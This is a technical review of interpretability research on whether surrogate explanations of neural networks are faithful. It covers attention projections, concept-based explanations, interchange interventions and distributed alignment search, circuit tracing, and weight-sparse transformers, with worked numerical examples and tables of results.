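Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer in three ways.

- **Projection.** They used singular value decomposition, a close relative of principal component analysis, to find the strongest directions among the keys and queries from 1,000 training strings. They then discarded all but the first few.
- **Clustering.** They sorted the same keys and queries into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster.
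- **One-hot attention.** They made each position take information only from the best-matching key. This method needs no sample of inputs.

Each version was tested on closing brackets at least 10 positions from their partners. Some strings had patterns of opening and closing that occurred in training, but with different bracket types. Others had new patterns or deeper nesting. The original networks were perfect on the familiar patterns, nearly perfect on the new ones, and about 75% accurate on the deeper strings.

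With only four directions left, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns, but it often failed on new patterns that the original got right. Simplifying the network by clustering produced a similar gap. Someone who studied either simplified version would have underestimated how well the original generalises.

One-hot attention, by contrast, matched the original closely on new patterns but was slightly more accurate than the original on deeper strings, so it would have overstated the network's accuracy on them. A surrogate can therefore be faithful on one kind of new input but not on another.

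One of the strongest directions encodes whether a bracket's depth is odd or even. Both the original and a version with eight directions sometimes attended two levels too high or too low, as we would expect if odd and even depths were easy to tell apart but exact depths were not. At depths of 11 and 12, just beyond the training data, the original often succeeded where the simplified version failed, presumably because it used finer distinctions in the directions that the projection had removed.

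The other task was to predict the next character of code. Friedman and colleagues trained larger transformers, with four layers of four attention heads each, on Java functions. (An attention head has its own keys and queries, and is unrelated to the head h.) They projected the keys and queries of one attention head at a time and counted how often the prediction changed, using only cases that the original model got right. Predictions changed more often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. There was no clear gap for more deeply nested Java, perhaps because real code offers many other clues about which bracket comes next.

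The gap also depended on what the network was predicting. It was small for spaces and for Java's reserved words, which can often be predicted from nearby characters, and larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function. Keeping only 16 of the 64 directions in one attention head reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the other languages. This head appeared to copy text from earlier in the function, which requires finding exactly the right place.

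Some of the gap may arise because the network is less confident about unfamiliar code, so that any disturbance changes more of its predictions, even if the discarded directions have no special role there. Disturbing the keys and queries at random by the same amount would help separate the two explanations. Friedman and colleagues note that the gap might shrink if the sample used to find the directions included the new kinds of input. That would help in the example where t equals s/10, but only if the analyst already knows which new inputs to expect.

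The no-free-lunch theorem guarantees only that a surrogate fails on some input. In these experiments, surrogates failed on inputs that the network was likely to receive and often handled correctly.

### Why a weak direction can matter

In the example with s and t, the network does not devote most of its activity to what it uses most. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) tested whether this happens in practice by training networks to report two unrelated facts about a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy fact was the value of one entry, and the hard fact was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. Each fact had its own output, so both were equally important to the task. The networks learned to report both perfectly on new lists.

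The easy fact nevertheless accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only two principal components, one of the networks still output the easy fact perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard fact was at chance and stayed there until they kept at least four. A plot of the first two components showed two distinct clusters, one for each value of the easy fact, and almost no sign of the hard one.

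The network's output depended on the weak direction, which was associated with the hard fact. When Lampinen and colleagues shifted the activations along this direction, the network's answers about the hard fact reversed, and its answers about the easy fact were unaffected. The shift needed was smaller than for the easy fact, so the output was more sensitive to movement along the weaker direction.

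The difference in variance between easy and hard facts partly reflected the history of training, since it narrowed when the networks learned the hard fact first. Facts that were true less often in the training data also took up less variance. The bias toward easy features is common but not universal. In one experiment on images, a popular type of network represented shape more strongly than colour, although it learned colour faster.

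This probably explains the results on brackets and code. If unfamiliar inputs require features that are rarer or harder to compute, those features will tend to have little variance, and a projection will discard them first. Lampinen and colleagues warn that the same bias may affect other methods that minimise squared reconstruction error, including sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of a few directions from a large learned set.

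### Letting the head choose the directions

Principal components can also be hard to interpret, because nothing makes them correspond to anything a person would recognise. Concept methods look for directions that do, such as "fur" or "wheel". Several of them use non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of activations A, with one row per image, as

A ≈ UWᵀ.

Each column of W is a direction that represents a concept, and each row of U gives the amount of each concept in one image. No entry in either matrix can be negative, so concepts cannot cancel each other out. The software shows what a concept means by displaying the parts of images where that concept is strongest.

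Two such methods, ICE and CRAFT, choose U and W to reconstruct the activations as closely as possible. Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, show that this can change the output. They took photographs that an image classifier had labelled correctly and gave its head CRAFT's reconstructions instead of the real activations. For photographs of trains, only 40% kept the correct label. Their own method, FACE, adds the head's outputs to the objective:

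½‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ · KL( h(A) ‖ h(UWᵀ) ).

The KL divergence here compares the head's probabilities before and after the replacement, and λ sets how much this matters relative to reconstruction.

In the example with s and t, the extra term can change which number we should keep if we can keep only one. Suppose the head assigns 99% probability to the answer given by the sign of t, and 50% to each answer when t is 0. Averaged over inputs and ignoring the ban on negative values, dropping t adds 0.5 to the reconstruction error and 0.64 to the divergence, while dropping s adds 50 to the reconstruction error and nothing to the divergence. It is therefore better to keep s when λ = 0, but better to keep t once λ exceeds about 78.

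If the divergence is small, the probabilities can't have moved far. We can measure how far they moved with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of |pᵢ − qᵢ| over all classes, where p and q are the probabilities before and after. It ranges from 0 to 1. Pinsker's inequality bounds this distance in terms of the divergence, and deriving it takes three steps.

1. Let S be the set of classes that have a higher probability under p than under q, and let P and Q be the total probability of S under p and q. The total variation distance is then P − Q.
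2. Merging all the classes into two groups, S and the rest, can never increase the divergence. KL(p‖q) is therefore at least P·log(P/Q) + (1 − P)·log((1 − P)/(1 − Q)).
3. This expression is 0 when Q = P. As Q moves away from P, its slope is (Q − P)/(Q(1 − Q)). Since Q(1 − Q) is never more than ¼, the slope is always at least 4|Q − P| in size, so the expression is at least 2(P − Q)².

Together these give

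total variation distance ≤ √(KL/2).

If the divergence is 0.02, the distance is therefore at most 0.1, so the probability of any class or group of classes can change by at most 10 percentage points. Bhusal and colleagues state the inequality for the full sum of |pᵢ − qᵢ|, so their limit is twice as large.

The inequality holds for any divergence, but the cap of 0.1 applies only where the divergence is at most 0.02. The table shows reconstruction error and average divergence for ResNet-34 with 25 concepts per class. The last column gives the formula's result for FACE.

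| Images | ICE: error, divergence | CRAFT: error, divergence | FACE: error, divergence | Cap for FACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | 0.148, 0.212 | 0.498, 0.110 | 0.375, 0.021 | 0.10 |
| ImageNet (objects) | 0.296, 0.359 | 0.451, 0.240 | 0.497, 0.220 | 0.33 |
| COCO (everyday scenes) | 0.308, 0.596 | 0.457, 0.600 | 0.462, 0.458 | 0.48 |

FACE has the lowest divergence on all three datasets, and ICE has the lowest reconstruction error, which confirms that the two goals differ. But the cap on how much probability could move to other classes is tight only on CelebA, where the network had four classes. On COCO, nearly half the probability could move. The caps also apply only to averages. An average divergence of 0.021 could mean 2.1 on one image in a hundred and 0 on the rest. For that one image, the formula gives a cap above 1, so it doesn't limit how much probability could move.

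Bhusal and colleagues also argue that the penalty makes the output respond almost linearly to changes in the concepts. The inequality doesn't support this, because it compares two outputs for the same image and doesn't limit how much the output changes when someone raises or lowers a concept such as "fur". When they deleted concepts in order, starting with the most important, accuracy fell faster with FACE than with rival methods, which suggests that FACE had identified concepts the head relies on. But no people judged the concepts, so reducing the divergence may have made them harder to understand.

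### Scoring an explanation as a surrogate

A concept method usually shows its user a few concepts for each class, with a score for each concept's importance. FACE's divergence doesn't test these scores, because it depends only on U and W. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (CVPR 2026), Kumar and Ahuja propose a measure called Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), which does test them.

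SURF treats the explanation as a linear surrogate for the network's last layer. It predicts a class's raw score by multiplying the amount of each of the class's concepts in the image by that concept's importance and adding up the results. It then compares these predictions with the network's outputs using two measures. The first is the average absolute error in the raw scores across all classes. The second compares the probabilities using the formula for total variation distance, although Kumar and Ahuja call it an earth mover's distance.

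Kumar and Ahuja avoid tests that delete concepts because setting one concept to zero may disturb others and, as with masked images, may give the head inputs unlike those it normally receives. These objections also apply to the deletion results for FACE.

Kumar and Ahuja tested SURF on a case with a known answer. The last layer of an image classifier is linear, so its weights give a perfect explanation, with one direction per class. SURF gave this explanation an error of 0. The total variation distance rose to 0.862 with random importance scores, and to 0.883 when the directions were random too. ICE's own measure gave a perfect result even for random importance scores, because it does not use them. Another measure feeds the concepts into a small network trained to reconstruct the activations. With one training method, it matched 9% of labels for the perfect explanation and 97.6% for the random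 one.

Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods on a ResNet-50 classifier with 101 types of object, allowing five concepts per class.

| Method | Error in raw scores | Total variation distance | Same label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
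| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |

They conclude that none of the methods is faithful. Even the sparse autoencoder moved about a fifth of the probability to other classes on average. In a supplement, Kumar and Ahuja report distances of 0.226 and 0.567 for it on two further classifiers. On a network that estimates people's ages from photographs, its predictions differed from the network's by 3.67 years on average, while the network's estimates differed from the true ages by 5.14 years.

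Most of the methods find a class's concepts using only images of that class. SURF uses those concepts to score every image, so the "rabbit" concepts also have to give sensible scores to photographs of aeroplanes. Kumar and Ahuja think this explains much of the error. If they are right, this is another fidelity gap on unfamiliar inputs. MCD and HU-MCD, which allow a concept to span several directions, did better, and only they improved steadily as the number of concepts grew.

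SURF penalizes explanations for the scale of their importance scores, which may be meant only to rank concepts. It uses the scores as coefficients, so scores that are all ten times too small would produce large errors. This may partly explain why CRAFT's distance of 0.878 is almost the same as for random concepts, even though CRAFT matches 90.6% of labels and the random explanation matches 1.3%. Fitting one scaling factor per method before measuring the error would show how much of it comes from scale. Scale can't explain all of the error, because Kumar and Ahuja also found low agreement between the surrogate's and the network's rankings of the 101 classes, which don't depend on scale. The rank correlation was 0.37 for the sparse autoencoder and at most 0.15 for the others.

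SURF works only at the last layer. The network is nonlinear between an earlier layer and the output, so a linear surrogate could fail even with the right concepts.

### Concepts learned from wrong labels

A designer can also start with a list of named concepts instead of discovering concepts and naming them afterwards. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model keeps a trained encoder unchanged and learns a projection from its activations to scores for named concepts, such as "striped" or "red". A new classifier then predicts the class from these scores alone. Learning the projection requires images with concept labels. The labelled images can come from a different dataset, or a vision-language model can supply the labels by estimating whether a description fits an image.

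*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) defines a faithful projection as one whose scores match the concepts present in the image. A model can have a faithful projection in this sense without agreeing with the original network, and it can agree with the network without having one.

The final classifier's accuracy is poor evidence that the concepts it uses are meaningful. On a data set with 100 classes, projecting activations onto random directions gave nearly the same accuracy as projecting them onto the same number of named concepts. Schmalwasser and colleagues explain that if the activations lie in an m-dimensional subspace, m or more random projections almost always contain enough information to recover them exactly. A trained classifier can then undo the projection and do what the original head did. This is probably also why,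 in Kumar and Ahuja's test, a trained reconstruction network working from random concepts could match 97.6% of labels.

The projection itself can survive wrong labels under one condition. Let a be the activations, c the correct label for a concept and c + δ the label used in training, so that δ is the error. For a linear projection fitted by least squares, the weights are

w = E[aaᵀ]⁻¹ E[a(c + δ)] = w* + E[aaᵀ]⁻¹ E[aδ],

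where w* is the result with correct labels. The two agree if E[aδ] = 0, which means that the errors are uncorrelated with every activation. (A constant activation stands in for the intercept.) Schmalwasser and colleagues derive the same condition for a wider class of models. Errors that satisfy it cancel out over many images.

Suppose one activation is 1 for images with a boat and −1 for the rest, another is 1 for images with water and −1 for the rest, and the four combinations are equally common. A vision-language model labels each image 1 for "boat" or −1 for "no boat", but it assigns 1 whenever it detects a boat or water, so it mislabels the quarter of images that show water without a boat. The score fitted to these labels is 0.5 + 0.5·boat + 0.5·water, which depends on water as much as on boats and is positive for a lake with no boats.

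Now suppose that someone reverses a quarter of the labels at random. The fitted score is 0.5·boat, which has the right sign for every image. This also breaks the condition, because reversing a label always moves it away from the truth, so the errors are correlated with the boat activation. But the errors only shrink the score. The condition guarantees the right weights, but a projection can still identify concepts correctly without it.

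Schmalwasser and colleagues tested this on artificial images of coloured, patterned shapes whose true concepts they knew. The middle column of the table shows how often the projection predicted the concepts correctly. For the last column, they replaced the trained classifier with a fixed rule that gives the correct class when applied to the true concepts. The column shows how often this rule chose the correct class out of 36 when applied to the predicted concepts.

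| Source of concept labels | Concepts correct | Classes correct, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| True labels, 25% random errors | 98% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 4% |

The trained classifiers were at least 99% accurate in all four cases, so their accuracy gave no sign of the problem. Grounding DINO often failed to detect concepts that were present, which explains its seemingly contradictory figures. Most concepts are absent from any one image, so a projection that nearly always outputs "absent" is usually right about the concepts but almost useless for identifying the class.

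Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest comparing sources of labels by the average correlation between the label errors and the activations. Grounding DINO ranked best, with the lowest correlation at 0.142, followed by CLIP at 0.152 and DINOv3 at 0.155. Given the 4% in the table, these small differences are a weak basis for choosing a source. Calculating the correlation also requires some correct labels.

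Correct concept labels can also produce a poor projection if the labeled images differ too much from those in the new task. When the projection learned its concepts from abstract patterns, it got 98% of concepts right on similar patterns but only 77% on the shapes, where the fixed rule found the right class 21% of the time. This mismatch has a warning sign that doesn't require concept labels for the new task. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish the activations of the two sets of images, and the more easily it did so, the larger the projection's errors tended to be (correlation above 0.9).

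### Formulas on frozen embeddings

Khorshidi, Yazdanjue and colleagues (2025), in *From Embeddings to Equations*, replace the head with explicit formulas. They take the final embedding from a large pretrained encoder, a list of 768 to 1,152 numbers. For each class, they search for a formula that computes the raw score from this embedding using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The evolutionary search starts with random formulas, combines and alters the better ones over many generations, and favours short formulas. From 30 runs, they pick the simplest result whose score on validation data is within one standard error of the best.

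On handwritten digits, the chosen formulas achieved an F1 score of 0.991, where 1 is perfect. They used only 17 of the 1,024 numbers in the embedding, and the typical formula contained 15 symbols. One of them is

d₆₁₈ + d₃₀₃ − d₁₂·d₉₀₁ / (d₆₁₈ + d₃₀₃ − 1.73),

where d₆₁₈ is number 618 in the embedding. Harder tasks needed longer formulas. Deciding whether a caption matched a photograph took about 270 symbols per formula for the same F1 score, and sorting newsgroup messages into 20 topics took about 109 for an F1 score of 0.810.

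Khorshidi and colleagues fitted the formulas they call surrogates to the correct answers for each task. There was no original head to imitate, so the scores measure accuracy rather than fidelity. To explain an existing head, researchers could run the same search with the head's outputs as the target.

The formulas are also easy to misread. All ten digit formulas begin with the term d₆₁₈, which adds the same amount to every raw score and so leaves the probabilities unchanged. This means d₆₁₈ affects the prediction only through the other places where it appears. Khorshidi and colleagues nevertheless rank it as the most important number for digits, based on how much it contributes to the raw scores.

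An even larger obstacle is that nobody knows what d₆₁₈ means. It is one number in the output of an image encoder with 24 layers and about 300 million weights, and Khorshidi and colleagues acknowledge that tracing it back to parts of an image requires another method. The numbers don't have stable meanings either. For text, the same two numbers, d₆₈₇ and d₁₁₂, were the most important both for judging sentiment and for identifying newsgroup topics, so neither is likely to stand for something as simple as "positive review".

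An analyst could treat d₆₁₈ as an output and explain it with LIME, then do the same for the other 16 numbers. Each explanation would hold only near one image, and its errors would carry into the formula. Suppose d₆₁₈ + d₃₀₃ is 1.80, which makes the denominator in the formula above 0.07. If LIME's estimate of d₆₁₈ is too low by 0.05, the denominator falls to 0.02, and the fraction becomes 3.5 times as large as it should be.

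## Does a matching surrogate reach its answers by the same steps as the network?

Three short programs can add the numbers a, b and c. One computes S = a + b and returns S + c. Another computes T = b + c and returns a + T. The third adds all three numbers at once. The programs agree on every input, so to find out which one a network's steps resemble, we have to change something inside the network and see how the output responds.

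### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention copies part of a network's internal state from one run into another. It has three steps.

1. Run the network on a "source" input and record the activations at some location.
2. Run it on a "base" input, but overwrite the activations at that location with the recorded ones before letting the run finish.
3. Make the corresponding swap in the readable program and compare the two outputs.

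Suppose we think a location in the network holds S. With base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 6), S is 3 in the base run and 9 in the source run, so swapping S in the program gives 9 + 3 = 12. The correct sums for the two inputs are 6 and 15, so a network that outputs 12 must have combined parts of both runs. If the location held only a, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If it held the full sum, the output would be 15, and if the network ignored the location, the output would be 6.

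One pair can't separate the two hypotheses here. The source raises a and c by the same amount, so swapping T instead of S also gives 1 + 11 = 12. The source (4, 5, 9) does separate them, because swapping S still gives 12 but swapping T gives 1 + 14 = 15.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is therefore an average over many pairs:

IIA = pairs with matching outputs after the swap / pairs tested.

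An IIA of 100% means that the network and the program gave the same answer after every swap. The score expected by chance depends on the task, and is about 50% if the answers are "yes" and "no" and equally common.

### Distributed alignment search

The location could be a group of neurons, but a network may spread one value over many neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that computes "p and q" from inputs of 0 or 1. Its two hidden units are

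h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q,

and it outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. To test whether h₁ holds p, take the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). In the program, the swap makes both values 1, so the output is "true". In the network, h₁ becomes 0.60 while h₂ stays at 0.94. The total is only 1.54, so the output is "false" and the test fails.

But the two activations are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so rotating them back gives p and q as the coordinates. Swapping the first coordinate and then reapplying the rotation gives a total of 1.88, so the network now outputs "true", as the program does. The network does store p separately from q, but along a direction that involves both units.

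Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such a rotation automatically. The analyst chooses a layer and how many directions to assign to each intermediate value in the program. The search then repeats four steps.

1. Rotate the base and source activations with a matrix R.
2. Copy the chosen coordinates from the source to the base. These coordinates define a representation subspace.
3. Rotate back and let the network finish.
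4. Compare the output with the program's output after the same swap, and adjust R by gradient descent to reduce the mismatch.

The network's own weights never change.

Geiger and colleagues tried this on a network that receives four objects, w, x, y and z, and decides whether w = x and y = z are both true or both false. The hypothesis was that the network first computes whether each pair is equal, then compares the two results. With 16 units per layer and eight directions for each intermediate value, DAS reached an IIA of 100% in the first layer, while a search over groups of neurons reached 60%. The gap is large, although both figures are the best of several runs and were measured on the same examples that DAS used to fit the rotation.

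A subspace that passes the test for "w = x" might only contain w and x, which the network compares later. Geiger and colleagues checked this by searching inside the subspace for the identity of w, but scored 51%, no better than chance. The same check gave a different result for BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another. The sentences differed in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace with an IIA of 100% for whether the first word implies the second, but this subspace split almost perfectly into one part for each word. A perfect IIA therefore shows that a subspace contains enough information to determine a value, but not that the network has already computed it.

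### What a more flexible search can find

DAS searches for a good alignment, so it might find one by chance. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on networks with random weights, which could not do the task. The IIA stayed at chance level in small networks, but rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-number input, because there was more random structure to search through.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the search may use any invertible map, not just rotations, it can align any program for a task with any network that solves the task, so a perfect alignment gives no evidence about the network's steps. The proof's other main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, and that some setting of each layer's activations can produce each possible output. Roughly, the activations then identify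 the input, so an unrestricted map can work like a lookup table that sends each swapped state to whichever activations give the required output.

Such a map might exist but be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues also searched for maps experimentally, using small invertible networks. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The program checks the order of the names and picks the one who isn't giving. On held-out examples, the flexible maps reached an IIA of 100% for untrained Pythia language models with random weights. For the largest model, with 410 million parameters, rotations came close to 100% only once the model was fully trained, and their IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy at the task.

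The flexible search failed when the program merely copied the first object in the equality task. IIA stayed near 50%, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to maps that were still too small. But the results for random models show that IIA can't be interpreted without knowing how flexible the search was. Restricting the search to rotations gives a more meaningful test, though it misses anything the network stores in a more complicated way. In either case, running the same search on an untrained copy of the network is a useful control.

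### Different programs for different inputs

An IIA of 70% could mean that the program is roughly right everywhere, or that it is exactly right for some inputs and wrong for the rest. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, try to separate these cases by assigning different programs to different inputs.

They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers, to add three numbers, a, b and c, each from 1 to 10. They used DAS to look for each number, each partial sum and the total in every layer. Up to layer 4, the three numbers were still separate. By layer 11, only the total remained. In between, no partial sum fitted perfectly, but a + b fitted best, probably because the model reads from left to right and can see a but not c when it processes b. The total had an IIA of 100% in every layer, but this is uninformative,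 because a large enough swap carries over everything that determines the answer.

To combine programs, Pîslar and colleagues first test swaps between all pairs of inputs. For each program, they then add inputs to a group, starting with those whose swaps succeed most often, as long as the IIA within the group stays above a threshold. They assign the largest group to its program and repeat the process with the remaining inputs. They assign any inputs left at the end to the trivial program that computes the answer in one step. These inputs do not count towards coverage, so raising the threshold lowers coverage. In layer 7 of the addition model, combinations covered more inputs than single programs at thresholds of 90% to 100%, but the difference disappeared at 80%.

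The second task was to evaluate logical expressions built from "and", "or" and "not", with 64 possible inputs. When Pîslar and colleagues required an IIA of 100%, single programs covered at most half the inputs. One combination of programs covered 75% and another covered 88%.

These figures need a baseline. If an intermediate value is "true" for half the inputs and we keep only those, swapping the value among them changes nothing in the program, so even a subspace that the network ignores would score 100%. One program could cover half the inputs this way, and a second could cover half of the rest, for a total of 75%. Only the 88% figure beats this baseline, provided that each program covers only inputs that share one value. The addition task is less vulnerable to this problem because inputs with the same value of a + b make up at most a tenth of the total.

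### Where a hypothesis holds

A group of inputs is more useful if we know what its members have in common. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) add this step in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They link two inputs if swaps in both directions give the output that the program predicts, and search for a large "bucket" in which at least 98% of pairs are linked. They then train a classifier to predict from an input's features whether it belongs in the bucket, and test it on new inputs.

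Their simplest example is a GPT-2 small model that they trained to compute

y = (A and B) or C,

where A, B and C are simple facts about the input, each true half the time. They began with a hypothesis that had no intermediate steps, only the output y, and found an early location where its IIA was 78%. Almost all the inputs in the bucket for this location had "A and B" false. For such inputs, y equals C, which suggests that the location held only C. A short calculation supports this. Swapping C alone gives the same result as swapping y in 81% of cases, close to the measured 78%.

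Li and colleagues then added "A and B" to the hypothesis as a separate step and repeated the procedure, which split this step into A and B. The result matches the formula above rather than (A or C) and (B or C), which gives the same output for every input. In this case, the inputs on which a hypothesis failed helped identify the network's steps.

The method also worked on Gemma-2-2B, which the researchers hadn't trained themselves. The model read ten short statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered questions such as "Who filled a cup?". The researchers hypothesized that it finds the answer by the position of the relevant statement. Only 24% of input pairs had a link, but the bucket consisted mainly of questions about the first three statements and the last one. Selecting inputs by these four positions gave an IIA of 90%. This result is not trivial, because a location that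 the network ignores would score about 25% if the positions are equally common. A classifier that used the model's internal features raised the IIA to 98%, although a classifier can also raise it by admitting fewer inputs.

A high score within a bucket can also be uninformative. In Llama-3.1-8B, Li and colleagues looked for a subspace that encodes the language spoken in a city separately from its country, continent and time zone. The overall IIA was 14.3%, but it was about 98% in two buckets, one for English-speaking cities and one for Spanish-speaking cities. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should leave the output unchanged, so an irrelevant subspace would also score highly. Li and colleagues rightly treat this result as a failure to represent language in general.

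The method needs a starting hypothesis, and most hypotheses tested so far involve a single intermediate value. Large buckets may be harder to find when several values interact.

### Replacing part of a language model

Researchers can also build a more readable network to stand in for the original, instead of proposing a program and looking for it in the network. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did this in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They kept a transformer's attention and replaced its multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each text position separately, with a "cross-layer transcoder". The transcoder has a very large set of features, only about a hundred of which are active at each position. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Training minimises the squared error in the MLP outputs plus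 a penalty for having many active features.

For an 18-layer model, the replacement model built from the largest transcoder, which had 10 million features, chose the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original got wrong, as well as easy ones where its confidence was 80% or more, so agreement on ordinary text may differ. Errors can accumulate because each layer receives the imperfect output of earlier ones.

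To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model that matches the original exactly. They hold the attention patterns and normalisation divisors fixed, as in Golden's method, and add an error term to each reconstruction. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes the error term as preserving the original MLP outputs.

The exact match is not evidence that the features are right, because an error term makes up whatever they miss. If an MLP outputs 5 and the features reconstruct 4.2, the error term is 0.8. If the features reconstructed nothing, the error term would be 5 and the match would still be exact. The local model shows how features and error terms combine to produce the output, but it can't trace an error term back to its causes or explain why attention moved information from one position to another.

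The better evidence comes from changing features in the original model and checking whether the effects match the local model's predictions. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "36+59=", one set of features represents the approximate size of the sum and another represents its last digit. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should then have produced 92, as if the model had added 6 to itself, but the answer was 91. Ameisen and colleagues report that the results of such tests usually match the predictions qualitatively, with some deviations. But the tests hold attention patterns fixed, so they can't detect effects that work by changing where the model attends.

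Several groups have since reproduced the method. According to Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen, public software now supports open models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

### Sparse models and bridges

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), researchers at OpenAI instead trained transformers to be easier to read from the start by forcing most weights to be zero, so that each unit has only a few connections. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The models learned to predict Python code, and the researchers searched each model for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model with the same overall prediction loss.

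One circuit determines whether a list closes with one bracket or two. It marks each opening bracket, averages the marks over the text so far, and outputs two brackets if the average is high enough. This average shrinks as the text gets longer, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Predicting a new failure is much stronger evidence about a model's steps than matching its usual outputs.

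To explain an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside it and joined the two with "bridges" before every attention block and every MLP. Each bridge has an encoder, which translates dense activations into sparse ones, and a linear decoder, which translates them back. The training objective has four parts:

- the sparse model's ordinary loss for predicting the next token;
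- the error in translating activations in both directions;
- the KL divergence from the dense model's output when a run starts in the dense model, crosses one bridge and finishes in the sparse model;
- the same divergence when a run starts in the sparse model and finishes in the dense one.

Unlike the local replacement models, this design has no error terms that could hide a mismatch. But a low loss would show only that one model's states can be translated into the other's at the boundaries between blocks. The two models could still compute the next state differently within each block.

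The evidence for shared mechanisms comes from two tests on four-layer models. In the first, Gao and colleagues gave the models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They set the sparse model's quote-type unit to its value for a single quotation mark, then used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In the second, they changed a unit that distinguishes lines ending in a colon, such as "while True:", from other lines, such as "return True". The dense model became more likely to output a colon, but the effect was weaker. These tests show that the bridges can find directions that control the dense model's output, but they don't show how the dense model computes the values along those directions.

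Gao and colleagues call the results on bridges preliminary. They do not expect the method to explain a frontier model completely, because sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. They suggest applying the method to narrow but important behaviour, such as deception.

The sparse models are also only partly readable. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim asked a language model to write a short rule for when each weight matters. They accepted a rule if switching the weight on only where the rule applied restored at least 75% of the weight's effect, and switching it on everywhere else restored at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to at most half the text. On new text, 15% of the nonzero weights in the model from Gao and colleagues reliably passed, compared with 0.4%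 in Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on different data. In a fairer comparison between a sparse and a dense model with the same design, both trained on simple stories, the rates were 9.6% and 1.5%. Sparsity helps, but most of the nonzero weights still had no rule that reliably passed, and even a passing rule describes when a weight matters without explaining what it computes.

### Can an open model explain a closed one?

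All these tests require access to a network's internals, which companies rarely give for their strongest models. Researchers often study an open model instead and hope that the findings carry over. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) measures whether they do. Unlike the other surrogates here, its "surrogate" is another large language model that was not fitted to the closed one.

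They compared 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, mainly on yes-or-no questions about a short passage. For each question, they measured how strongly a model favoured "yes" over "no" as the difference between the two answers' log probabilities. They then removed one sentence at a time from the passage and recorded how much this difference changed. The method needs only output probabilities, which some companies provide.

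Across all pairs of models that Chlenski and colleagues compared, the median squared correlation was 0.718 for the models' preferences for "yes", 0.451 for the effects of removing a sentence, and 0.168 for the effects of removing a single word. Models that give similar answers therefore often differ in which parts of the text support those answers.

Part of the gap arises because competent models agree on most answers anyway, and this agreement is enough to produce a high correlation. The gap shrinks or disappears among questions with the same correct answer, and it reverses when both models are right.

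| Questions | Preference for "yes" | Effect of removing a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is "yes" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is "no" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "Yes", both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "No", both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The last two rows exaggerate the reversal because keeping only correct answers narrows the range of preferences, which tends to lower their correlation. The effects of removing a sentence agree moderately in every row, so a more robust conclusion than the reversal is that agreement on answers is a poor guide to agreement on reasons.

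Similar internals are also a poor guide to whether two models work alike. The open models had very similar average attention patterns, with a median squared correlation of 0.904. But one model's attention predicted almost nothing about how another model, open or closed, would respond when a sentence was removed (0.002).

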